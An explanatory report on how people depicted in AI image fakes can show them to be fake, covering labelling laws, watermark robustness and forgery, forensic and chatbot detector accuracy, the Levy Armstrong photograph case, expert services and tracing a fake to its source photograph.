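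Article 50 has no million-user threshold. It requires suppliers to mark synthetic images in a form that software can read, and to make them detectable as AI output, again as far as is technically feasible. According to Indicator, all suppliers offering their products in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable in some way. The promise to build a public detector comes from a voluntary code of practice. By August, 82 companies and organisations had signed the relevant section, including Google, which announced its decision in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Fines under the Act can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

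Two more California requirements take effect in January 2027. Large platforms will have to check uploads for provenance data and show users what they find, which should improve on the poor labelling rates in Indicator's audits. The state will also bar sites that host AI generators from knowingly offering any that omit the required disclosures. The second rule could matter more for the teacher because it may cover sites that distribute unmarked open-weight models, though it won't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

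In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS tested how well companies had complied with California's law. They chose thirteen that met its traffic threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and Grok, and ran 243 tests. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector, which Indicator called an apparent breach of the law. Only one of the other six had a detector that identified every image from the company's own generator. The thirteen included no nudification apps, so these results cover the part of the market where images are most likely to be marked.

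### How much handling can a mark survive?

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of edit that anyone could make with a phone or a social media app, such as crops, rotations, compression, colour filters and added text. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm in 1,000, SynthID-O and seven published alternatives performed as follows:

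| Handling | SynthID-O detected | Best alternative detected |
|---|---|---|
| Edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
| Edits at their most severe | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Severe combinations of edits | 98.1% | 56.0% |

The weakest alternative found fewer than 5% of its marks after the severe combinations, so watermarks differ greatly in how well they survive editing. The test is limited because Google DeepMind was measuring its own product, and the version it tested is not the one behind the Gemini check. The 30 edits also may not reproduce all the damage to a fake that has gone through a group chat, a screenshot and a repost. EBU found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image when someone had photographed it on a screen, which is how a worried friend might save a picture from somebody else's phone.

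Meta's detector did worse in a small independent test. In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 images with Muse Image, Meta's image model, and the detector recognised all of them. Reuters then cropped each to between a third and a half of its original size, and the detector failed to verify 55% of them, as GDN Online reported. Meta, which had advertised that the tool could identify cropped images, replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Forty images are too few for a precise rate, but crops of that size are common when someone wants to show only a face or a body.

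As with credentials, the teacher should check the least edited copy she can find. For a watermark, it should also be the least cropped. Google's help page recommends that anyone checking a screenshot crop it to just the picture and avoid uploading several pictures joined together.

Deliberate attacks damage watermarks far more than ordinary handling does. In *PGID*, Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) studied four academic watermarks that a generator adds while creating an image. The attackers had no access to the generator. Under a removal attack, detection of three of the watermarks fell to between 0% and 25%, while the fourth remained detectable more often. With the paper's proposed defence, detection of all four returned to between 97% and 100%.

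Those figures don't transfer to SynthID, which Google adds to finished pictures by a different method. The defence needs the original generator, so only the company that runs that generator can apply it. Duong and colleagues suggest using it as a second check when the ordinary one finds nothing but the company still suspects that its generator made the picture. A person who got a negative result from a public tool might have good grounds to ask the company to check the picture again.

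Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That is probably enough to stop many people like the teacher's colleague, who may not know the watermark is there. Someone who does know can choose a generator that doesn't add one, so whether the fake ever had a watermark matters more to the person depicted than how robust a good watermark is.

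### Three answers about one photograph

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota, over a protest at a church in Saint Paul where a local immigration official was a pastor. Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked composed as an agent led her away. About half an hour later the White House posted the same scene on X, but in its version she was sobbing. The post called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

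The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reported that Google's tool detected the alteration. Its journalists gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's picture. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two, and that Noem's picture appeared to be the original.

After publication, a Google spokesperson told the journalists that the company couldn't reproduce the result and asked them to try again. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) reports that in the second test Gemini didn't mention SynthID, although the journalists had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, though she looked stoic only in Noem's version. When the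 journalists asked a third time, less than an hour later, Gemini referred to SynthID again but answered that the image was not made with Google AI.

The journalists sent Google the files and described their prompt, though they hadn't kept its exact wording. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy but never explained it. The public had no other way to read a SynthID mark at the time, so nobody outside Google could tell whether the first test had wrongly found a mark or the third had missed one.

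The alteration was never really in doubt, so Levy Armstrong didn't need the watermark to prove it. Noem's version had appeared first, and image searches found no earlier copy of the one that showed Levy Armstrong crying. Her attorney, Jordan Kushner, was at the arrest and said that she was calm. The White House didn't dispute the alteration, and a spokesman responded that "the memes will continue".

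Most people in Levy Armstrong's position have less evidence than she did. If Noem had posted nothing and the White House had insisted that its picture was real, Levy Armstrong's case that the picture was fake would have rested on her attorney's word and a tool that gave three different answers in one day. An opponent could have quoted whichever answer suited them. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer who was not on the case, told The Intercept that the altered picture could conceivably prejudice the proceedings against her, because some people might read weakness and fear as guilt. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, did not expect a judge to impose any meaningful sanction.

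Six months later, Maarten Schenk's *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reported a different fault in the same tool. When a user uploaded a second file to a chat, Gemini seemed to repeat its verdict on the first. Schenk tested this with photographs and videos that he had taken himself or made with Gemini, so he knew which were real. He uploaded one real file and one AI-generated file to each of four chats, in varying order, and in all four the second file received the first one's result. Gemini would therefore report a real photograph as AI-generated if the user uploaded it after a fake, and would clear a fake uploaded after a real photograph.

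The teacher would naturally make this comparison, putting her real portrait beside the fake. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' own tests appeared to confirm it. Results from before that date are worth rechecking if the user had uploaded more than one file in the same chat. The fault doesn't obviously explain the Levy Armstrong results, since in the first test Gemini gave different verdicts on files in a single chat.

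Schenk suspected that the trouble came from putting the detector inside a chatbot, which has to call the detector and then report the result. The second answer to The Intercept fits this, because Gemini may never have called the detector. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 doesn't help much if the chatbot reports the wrong result. OpenAI's tool is a separate page that displays the result directly. Anyone who has to use Gemini should start a new chat for each file, check that the answer refers to SynthID, repeat the test, and save the file, the prompt and the complete reply.

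### When a real photograph carries an AI mark

Watermarks can also mislead people when the detector works as intended. Suppose the teacher answers the accusation with a genuine photograph of herself at her sister's wedding that same afternoon, and her colleague circulates a copy with an AI company's watermark added. The detector will correctly report the watermark, and people may conclude that the wedding photograph is the fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, which makes authentic material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. An official photographed taking a bribe could also use this attack by spreading a watermarked copy of the photograph and citing the detector's result to claim it is fake.

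One of the two ways to get such a mark is to forge it. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) examined watermarks that generators add as they create an image, and found that an attacker with a single marked image could make unmarked images pass as marked. The paper used a score on which 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance at telling forged images from unmarked ones, and 1 means that it always ranks the forged ones as more likely to carry the mark. The existing designs it tested scored close to 1. The paper's own design, which varies the mark from image to image, resisted the attacks better.

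These were again academic marks, and the result doesn't show that anyone can forge SynthID. Gowal and colleagues recognise forgery as a threat, and mention that an attacker might use it to falsely attribute incriminating content to someone. Google ties each mark to the image that contains it, so that a mark copied from one image is less likely to work in another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep fingerprints of the images it generates, and accept a mark only if the image matches a stored fingerprint. A forged image would fail that test because the company never made it. But storage is expensive and false matches increase as the collection grows, so the company would have to delete old fingerprints, possibly before a dispute began.

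The other way is to make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph, which causes the editing tool to add an accurate mark. A detector that reports only "AI-generated or modified" then discredits a photograph that is true in every important respect. Young and colleagues want the detector to show where the edit was made, along with a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge for themselves. The teacher could then show that the AI had only brightened a corner of the sky.

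In either case her best defence is the earlier, unmarked file, because the planted mark exists only in the altered copy. The possibility of planting a mark also slightly weakens a positive result that favours her, since a head teacher might wonder whether she had marked a genuine photograph herself. That seems far-fetched for most school or workplace disputes. Finding the mark in the copy that the colleague circulated would remove that doubt, unless he had only passed on a copy that she had marked.

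A credential and a watermark can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues gave AI-generated images a C2PA record that described a human edit and didn't mention AI, but the images still carried an AI watermark. A validator that checked only the record found a valid signature, and a watermark detector found the mark, but neither tool used the other's result. The researchers signed the records with a certificate they had issued themselves, so a validator using C2PA's list of accepted authorities should not have called them "trusted". But a record from a trusted signer could have the same problem, because a signature doesn't guarantee that the description is complete.

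The researchers propose running both checks and comparing the results. This correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including compressed, cropped and simulated screenshot versions. The score was perfect partly because the test was controlled and the researchers knew which watermark to look for. The method can still help someone whose opponent relies on a credential. If the credential lists only human editing but the pixels contain an AI company's watermark, the credential has probably left something out.

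### Linking the mark to a signed record

If an image's provenance record is stripped, C2PA lets a checker use a watermark to find a stored copy. Microsoft's proposal builds on this. When the generator makes an image, it would sign the record, store a copy and hide the copy's reference number in the image. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* describes the same possibility for SynthID.

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from records, watermarks and fingerprints, assuming that a secure online service had generated and signed the image. Only 20 justified high confidence. In each of those, either the file still had a valid record whose hash matched it, or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. A forged watermark would not meet this standard, because it would lead to no record or to one for a different picture. A watermark added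 by a trivial edit would lead to a record that could show that the edit was trivial.

The hash makes this method secure but unhelpful to many people depicted in fakes. If the teacher has only a screenshot or a compressed copy, the hash can't match. The reference number may also be unreadable. Under the severe combinations of edits, SynthID-O still detected 98% of marks, but it read only about 89% of the bits in their hidden messages correctly, before any error correction. A damaged mark could therefore show that a company's software was involved without leading to the record.

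Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the rest. This would protect people from planted marks, but it would also hide a result the teacher badly needs. Even if her screenshot contained a clear OpenAI watermark, a public tool that followed the recommendation would show her nothing. OpenAI and Google currently report a watermark even when no record accompanies it. This serves her better, as long as the tool clearly reports what it detected and whoever judges her case knows that a real photograph can carry an AI mark.

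## How accurate is forensic detection on the images people face?

Many fakes reach the person depicted with no credential and no readable watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compared several detectors on images posted to X and found a SynthID mark in only 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, many of them posted while OpenAI was still introducing the watermark. For the rest, a person or tool has to judge from the image itself. For the teacher, that could be her head teacher, an online detector, a chatbot or a paid expert.

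### What the methods look for

Most online detectors are trained classifiers. Developers show a neural network many images labelled as real or generated, and it learns whatever separates the two groups. For example, many generators compose a picture in a compressed form, then expand it into pixels with a component called an autoencoder. This expansion can leave faint patterns that a classifier can detect. As with a watermark decoder, the result is a score that the tool compares with a threshold. A classifier can be run on any image file, including a screenshot, but it works best on images like those it was trained on. It may also rely on features that have nothing to do with whether an image was generated. *Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of autoencoder traces, found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform in real use. The researchers also warned the creators of Chameleon,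 a popular test set, about a shortcut in its metadata that could let a detector score well without analysing the images themselves.

Sensor noise ties a photograph to a camera. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in exactly the same way, so each camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern in its photographs. A standard model is:

photograph = scene × (1 + *K*) + random noise

Here *K* is the sensor's pattern. To estimate it, an examiner takes several dozen photographs from the camera, subtracts a smoothed version of each from the original, and combines the remainders so that the scenes and random noise average out. The examiner then looks for *K* in the disputed image. A wholly generated picture should not contain it. If the colleague had edited a photograph from the teacher's own phone, the pattern should appear in any unedited areas and be missing from the rest. The teacher could supply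 her phone for comparison. But the method needs the original file or something close to it, because compression, resizing and screenshots weaken the pattern or shift it out of alignment. Modern phones also merge and correct several exposures, which makes the pattern harder to find.

Compression leaves another kind of trace. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. If someone pastes a new face into a JPEG and saves the result, the face and its surroundings may have different compression histories, and an examiner can map the difference. Each time a platform recompresses the whole picture, the earlier traces become harder to detect, so this method, too, works best on the file closest to the source.

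Lighting and geometry are visible in the picture, so an examiner can check them on a screenshot. Lines drawn from shadows through the objects that cast them should lead back to the light source, and the parallel edges of a table or a wall should converge as perspective requires. A close portrait may not have enough shadows or straight edges for these checks. An edited photograph may pass them because most of its geometry is real.

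Finally, people can ask a multimodal model, a general AI model that accepts pictures as well as text, whether an image is fake. This also works on a screenshot, and the model can use general knowledge about the world. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. The Chinese model Kimi flagged it, partly on the grounds that the real sign had survived. A GPT model accepted it because the lighting and terrain looked right. Gemini can also check for a watermark, and a user may not be able to tell whether its answer came from that check or from the model's own judgement.

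### What a detector's verdict is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine images. A "fake" result is then nine times as likely for a fake as for a genuine image, so its likelihood ratio is 9. If a head teacher initially thought there was a 50% chance that an image was fake, a "fake" result should raise that to 90%. If they initially thought the chance was 10%, the result should raise it only to 50%, because multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds.

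The same detector wrongly labels the image genuine for one in ten truthful victims. That result has a likelihood ratio of 10% / 90%, or about 0.11. It lowers the first head's estimate of the probability that the image is fake from 50% to 10%, and the sceptic's from 10% to about 1%.

As with wider use of watermarks, a better detector would fail fewer victims but do more harm to each one it failed. If it caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, it would miss the fake for only one truthful victim in 100, but a head who had thought the picture equally likely to be real or fake would then be 99% sure it was real. Young and colleagues call it a paradox that the misses of the most trusted detectors are likely to be the most devastating.

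Many tools report a score instead of a verdict. *TRIED*, a WITNESS paper by anlen and Wojciak about what detectors should offer their users, reports that fact-checkers often find these scores difficult to interpret. A score of "86% fake" doesn't necessarily mean that the image has an 86% probability of being fake. The network behind the score learnt to score fakes high and real photographs low, but that training doesn't guarantee that 86% of the images scoring 86% are fakes, especially if they differ from the training images. In one comparison in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, the scores separated AI images from the others at a very low threshold, so even a low score could have pointed to a fake.

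Even an accurate score depends on the mix of images behind it. Suppose the developers tested their detector on a collection in which half the images were fakes, and exactly 86% of those scoring 86% really were fakes. For a score *s* and a share *f* of fakes in the collection, the likelihood ratio is:

ratio = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*f* / (1 − *f*)]

With *s* at 86% and *f* at 50%, the ratio is about 6, so the sceptic who began with a 10% estimate that the image was fake should raise it to about 41%. If 90% of the collection had been fakes, the ratio would be about 0.7, and a result of "86% fake" would be mild evidence that the image was genuine. A head teacher can't do this calculation unless the tool's makers publish how they tested it.

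### Tests on images in circulation

Two studies from 2026 tested detectors on images that had actually circulated. Yu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news sites, fact-checks and social media, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers included a fake only if documentary evidence showed it was fake, such as the creator's own admission or the original photograph. The generator was often unknown, as it would be for most victims. The team tested 24 detectors, including general multimodal models.

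In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a test set for detectors from X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to misleading posts. It contained 10,866 AI images posted between 2023 and 2025 and an equal number of genuine photographs with false captions. They sorted the images with keywords and an AI model, which agreed with a manual check about nine times in ten, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

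The table gives a selection of the results.

| Detector | Study | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (multimodal) | Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | 38 |
| Kimi K3 (multimodal) | Yu and colleagues | 57% | 3.1% | 18 |
| B-Free (classifier) | Yu and colleagues | 36% | 3.1% | 12 |
| FakeVLM (multimodal, specialised) | Yu and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 1.3 |
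| PGC (classifier) | Yu and colleagues | 16% | 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-mini (multimodal) | Chrysidis and colleagues | 55% | 15% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B (multimodal) | Chrysidis and colleagues | 70% | 31% | 2.3 |
| B-Free (classifier) | Chrysidis and colleagues | 53% | 28% | 1.9 |

No detector in either study caught much more than 70% of the fakes, so the 90% detection rate in the worked example is generous. A "fake" result from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best performer overall in Yu and colleagues' study, would still raise a head teacher's estimate that an image is fake from 50% to 97%. Gemini labels four in ten fakes "real", so a "real" result would lower the estimate only from 50% to 29%. A "fake" result from PGC, a detector presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, would barely change anyone's estimate.

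B-Free's false-alarm rates differ widely between the two studies. One reason may be the genuine photographs they used. Yu and colleagues chose theirs from sources with photographers' credits or archive records, while those in the other study had been circulating on X and had probably been copied and compressed more. If this explains the difference, the higher rate is closer to what the teacher should expect for a snapshot from a group chat.

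The multimodal models may also do worse in private disputes than their results suggest. Yu and colleagues had both the whole post and a crop of the image alone for 126 fakes. On the crops, Gemini's detection rate fell from 78% to 60%, and GPT-5.6-sol's fell from 62% to 34%. Most of the drop came from posts where cropping removed either visible signs of AI, such as a generator's logo, or a caption that the model could compare with known events. The models may also have seen some of these famous fakes in training. They would have less evidence to use in the teacher's case because they have no record of what happened in the staff room. The classifiers did slightly better on the crops, which suggests giving a chatbot the whole post and a classifier only the image.

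Detectors are much less accurate on circulating images than on laboratory benchmarks. Yu and colleagues compared them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted. Guessing scores 50%. All ten classifiers scored lower on the circulating images than they averaged across eight older benchmarks. One that the team trained averaged 95% on the older benchmarks and scored 61% on the circulating images. A different threshold would not have closed the gap, because the classifiers also became worse at ranking fakes above genuine photographs.

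Microsoft's estimate shows a similar gap. Young and colleagues speculate that good proprietary detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy in Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier test on social media fakes, and *VendorBench-100* notes that those results fell well short of the vendors' marketing claims.

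Two of the detectors in *Abductive Corroboration* flagged no real images as fake on part of the paper's data from X. One caught fewer fakes than any other model in the comparison, but the other caught a large share. A victim with access to a detector like the second would have useful evidence if it flagged her image.

Detectors also go out of date. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the detector RINE caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Its false alarm rate stayed at roughly 30%, so the likelihood ratio of a "fake" result fell from about 2.5 to about 1.3. Anyone relying on a detector should find out when its makers last updated it.

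### Do several detectors help?

A person who gets an unwelcome result can try another tool, which sometimes works. Ninety-four of the fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection got past all ten classifiers, but Gemini detected 45 of them. B-Free detected 79 fakes that Gemini missed. But detectors often miss the same fakes. For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors labeled the image real.

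Using more tools also increases the chance of a false alarm. If three detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine images, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine photograph is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Someone who wants to disown a real photograph could keep trying tools until one flags it, then show only that result. The teacher will be more convincing if she lists every tool she used, including those that did not flag the image.

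For the same reason, a head teacher should be careful about multiplying likelihood ratios. Two "fake" results, each with a ratio of 9, would have a combined ratio of 81 only if the detectors erred independently, and the 222 shared misses suggest that they often don't.

### Edits, nudes, copies and skin tone

Small edits are the hardest fakes to detect. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 edited images paired with the original photographs. In 17 of these pairs, most detectors accepted both versions as real. One pair came from a fire-safety dispute in China, in which somebody had submitted an edited photograph as proof that a hazard was gone. The edit removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop. None of the 24 detectors both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. A bottle added to the teacher's hand would pose a similar problem.

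Neither field study reports a separate figure for nudified images, and both drew on public posts and news events, where such images seldom appear. The results for partial edits are probably the closest guide, though nudifying a photograph changes more of it than removing two vehicles does. Detectors may struggle with nudified images because many are built to analyse faces, and the face in a nudified photograph is genuine (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*). Chatbots' safety filters may also block these images. In an experiment by Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026, *Beyond Generation*), Gemini 3's filter blocked an ordinary portrait.

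Copying and compression weaken many of the traces that detectors use. The detector B-Free had a balanced accuracy of 97% on a standard collection of AI images, but 72% on a collection that included images sent through platforms or photographed from a screen. The two collections also differ in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole drop. According to anlen and Wojciak, one detector correctly flagged an AI image but then classified a cropped or lower-resolution copy as authentic. The least processed copy is the best to test, as it is with credentials and watermarks.

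Detectors can also flag genuine photographs as fake, which is a risk for a teacher who offers her own as evidence. *Deepfakes* (2025) points out that the "real" images in most benchmarks are low in resolution and predate the automatic enhancement in today's phones. Detectors trained on them may therefore mistake an ordinary phone photograph for a fake. Annotations can also cause false alarms. Wojciak and anlen describe a video offered as evidence against protesters in Georgia, which a detector flagged as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle. The teacher should submit clean copies and keep any marked-up version separate.

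Skin tone may also affect accuracy, but the evidence comes from cases and training data, not measured error rates on circulating images. Experts who helped WITNESS reported that dark skin and heavy compression had together hindered their analysis of a video of a Ghanaian politician. They also found that popular detectors had been trained largely on white faces and were more likely to label content showing other people as fake. This would make a "fake" result weaker evidence for a Black teacher trying to prove that an image of her is fake. If a detector caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged 30% of genuine photographs of people who look like her (invented figures), a "fake" result would have a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9, and would raise a head's confidence that the image is fake from 50% to only 75%. The detector would also be more likely to flag her own genuine photographs.

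### Asking a chatbot, or just looking

Chrysidis and colleagues found that people writing Community Notes often linked to replies from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence that an image was AI-generated. In their test, Grok 4.1 Fast caught 52% of AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

Salamon and colleagues tested six multimodal models on 350 generated portraits and 50 real ones. Even on these clean laboratory images, the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged only 79% accuracy, and the six models averaged 50% on portraits from Gemini 3. The researchers then showed each model a real portrait beside a generated one and asked which was fake. This helped the GPT models slightly, but Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 63% to 46%. On pairs with a Gemini 3 portrait, the six models averaged 44%, so they picked the real portrait as the fake more often than not. If the teacher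 puts her staff portrait beside the fake and asks a chatbot to choose, it may say that her real portrait is the fake.

The models' explanations don't help people tell which answers to trust. One of the researchers checked a sample of the explanations and found that wrong answers also came with coherent reasoning. A head teacher could easily take a fluent paragraph about natural skin texture and consistent shadows as proof that the picture is real.

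Unaided people may do no better. A 2022 study found that people could hardly tell synthetic faces from real ones, and generators have improved since. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) tested people on faces from five generators, some of them recent, and examined whether training helped and whether the benefit lasted five months. According to the study, context, purpose and time pressure could change how people judge images in a news feed or a chat. In the teacher's case, the head also knows her. He might notice a wrong scar or a ring she never wears, which experiments with strangers' faces can't measure. But what he already thinks of her might also influence his judgment.

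People seem to do better when they can look things up. Contributors to Community Notes can cite outside evidence, such as satellite images that contradict a claimed location. But among posts with AI images that received a note, the first note typically appeared nearly 12 hours after the post, and raters reached a consensus on a note for only about 30% of the posts. Community Notes also doesn't cover pictures shared in a school group chat.

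### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS has run a service since March 2023 that gives outsiders access to forensic specialists. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* describes its purpose as analysing suspected AI content that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. Executive director Sam Gregory said local journalists, human rights defenders and fact-checkers can submit material, in a conference session recorded in Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025). He also called non-consensual sexual images of women the most widespread threat from deepfakes, but the women pictured are not among those who can submit material. They would need a journalist or a human rights group to take up their case, and a private workplace dispute would probably fall outside the service's purpose. WITNESS's *News and Events* announced the first regional version, which was set up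 for Brazil's October 2026 election and also works with fact-checkers.

According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the Force's cases. Only 5% of the cases were images, while 64% were audio recordings and the rest videos, so this is not a failure rate for images. In a third of cases, the experts turned to other methods, such as checking metadata or the accounts that had shared the material.

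Gregory described three audio cases. In one, the experts confirmed that a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible was real. In another, they couldn't determine whether a walkie-talkie message ordering the bombing of civilians was real. In the third, recordings that a politician had dismissed as AI-generated turned out to be genuine.

Two image cases are closer to the teacher's. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake that appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo through several public detectors. The tools gave conflicting results, and one flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, who had better tools, concluded that the suspect image was manipulated. The other case was a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute. The experts' own detectors gave conflicting results, and the teams had to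 trace related accounts, compare similar images and use further analysis tools to establish that the photograph was authentic.

These cases led WITNESS to propose the TRIED benchmark, a standard for useful detectors. Under this standard, a detector should work on the low-quality copies people really have, explain its results, be affordable and usable for its intended audience, perform fairly across different groups, stay up to date, and fit into a wider investigation. The explanation would help the teacher most. It would tell her what kinds of image the tool could handle, show which part of the picture looked altered, and warn her if her screenshot was too poor to judge. The standard would not help her identify the colleague, because anlen and Wojciak want detectors to withhold information about who made or shared an image, to protect privacy.

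WITNESS also helped Microsoft and Northwestern University build a test set. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) describes the set, which contains more than 50,000 images, videos and audio clips, with a small number from each of many generators. The designers plan to add samples from new models as they appear, which should make it harder for a detector to score well if it only recognizes fakes from older models.

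### Paying for an expert

Young and colleagues recommend that developers give the strongest detectors only to trusted partners, limit how often those partners can use them, and withhold the scores, because attackers can learn from repeated access. This is sensible security, but it means the teacher can't use the best tools directly. The detectors anyone can buy may not be much better than the free ones. Paid tools aren't always reliable, as anlen and Wojciak note, and some free services raise their prices once people depend on them.

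She could instead hire a forensic examiner, who can combine a detector with the other methods and explain how each might fail. Few examiners publish a price for authenticating a single image, and the cost varies with the country, the quality of the file and whether the examiner must also give evidence. To use invented figures, ten hours' work at £150 an hour would cost £1,500 before any hearing. That might be worth paying to save a career, but few people would pay it to settle a family argument. A court also might not admit the report. The work may be growing too, because the "deepfake defence" adds another level of scrutiny to the analysis of files, according to *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, a survey of forensic practitioners (MacDermott, 2026).

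The fee doesn't guarantee an answer. Some of the Force's experts declined cases because the files were too poor for a reliable result, and an examiner with only a screenshot can't use sensor noise and will find little in the compression traces. Before paying for a full report, the teacher should ask for a short preliminary opinion on whether her copy is good enough to analyse. She should also ask what the examiner's error rates are on images like hers and how the report would word an inconclusive finding, since her employer might read "no evidence of manipulation" as proof that the picture is real.

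## Can people disprove a fake with their own photographs and records?

A person who finds the photograph behind a fake may not need an expert to compare the two. A head teacher, for example, can see that both pictures show the same face, collar and crooked picture frame. This works best when the fake is an edited version of a photograph that the person depicted owns or can find. In Nekima Levy Armstrong's case, the unaltered photograph of her arrest was already public.

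### Tracing a fake to its source

Suppose the colleague's AI editor kept the face and collar from the teacher's staff portrait and added a classroom and a bottle.

She should save the fake before asking anyone to take it down. Besides the file, she needs the full web address, the account name, the time of the post and the surrounding comments. It helps if someone with no stake in the dispute opens the same address and saves the page too, because the colleague may later claim she invented the post. Sexual images of anyone under 18 are an exception. In many countries it is a crime to keep a copy, sometimes even for the person shown, so it is safer to note the address and leave the copying to the police or a hotline.

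Next she looks for the source, first in her own phone, backups and old posts, then in pictures that other people took of her. Many social networks let users download everything they have uploaded, often with dates. A reverse image search, which finds web pages containing similar pictures, may work better if she crops the fake to the parts she believes are real. If the image is intimate, cropping also keeps her from having to send the rest to a search company. With a face swap, she can crop out her face and search for the body and the room, since the best possible match is the same picture with its original face.

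To compare the two pictures, she resizes and rotates one until the eyes and collar line up, then subtracts it from the other:

difference at each point = brightness in the fake − brightness in the aligned original

Many image editors can do this subtraction. Where the colleague left the portrait alone, the result should be close to zero, apart from speckle caused by compression. To use invented figures on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the difference might be 2 or 3 across her collar and 60 where the bottle is. Some AI editors redraw the whole picture, including the parts that look untouched, so the subtraction leaves differences everywhere. In that case she should compare shapes, such as strands of hair, creases in the fabric and the edges of shadows. Two separate photographs rarely match on all of these, even when taken a second apart.

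A match shows that the pictures share an origin, but not which came first. The colleague could say that the picture of the teacher drunk is the real one and that the teacher cleaned it up for the website.

Dates can settle this. If the school published the portrait in September and the drunken scene supposedly took place the following March, the colleague has no answer, because a photograph taken in March wouldn't match a September portrait down to each strand of hair. If nobody says when the scene took place, she can show only that the portrait was published first, and he can reply that the other picture was already on somebody's phone. The date inside her own file won't help much because anyone can change it. Dates that other people control are better, such as those in the school's website records, an old email with the portrait attached, or a public web archive.

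The original photograph may also help, because it often has more detail than the fake and may include edges that the fake has lost. The photographer probably took several portraits that day. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, advises people to ask for outtakes from different angles, because manipulating one image is usually easier than editing several convincingly in the same way. If the portrait were the altered version, it would be hard to explain four more frames with the same light and collar.

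Sometimes the photograph used to make a fake also gives a clue to who made it. Anyone could have copied a portrait from a public website. If the fake was made from a holiday photograph that the victim had sent to five friends, the list of suspects is much shorter, though any of the five could have forwarded it.

### When there is no source to find

An AI generator can use the same portrait as a reference to produce a new picture with a different pose, expression and light. The face is recognisably hers, but the strands of hair don't match and subtracting the portrait from the fake shows nothing useful, so the comparison can no longer prove that the fake was made from the portrait.

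The teacher can still compare the picture with the real world. The ADM+S Centre suggests checking a doubtful restaurant receipt by asking whether the restaurant exists and was open that day. If the fake is supposed to show her classroom, she could photograph the real one and show that the windows are on the other side, which would be good evidence. If it shows a sofa and a plain wall, there is nothing to check. Small differences may not persuade anyone either, because people move furniture and change their hair.

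That leaves evidence about what she was really doing, which is where signed photographs might come in.

### How a camera signs a photograph

Capture signing began as a way to defend real footage. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that WITNESS and the Guardian Project started building such tools about fifteen years ago because real footage from places such as Syria was being called false. Their work became ProofMode, a capture app. They also argued that every camera should have a similar mode, and approached Apple around 2016.

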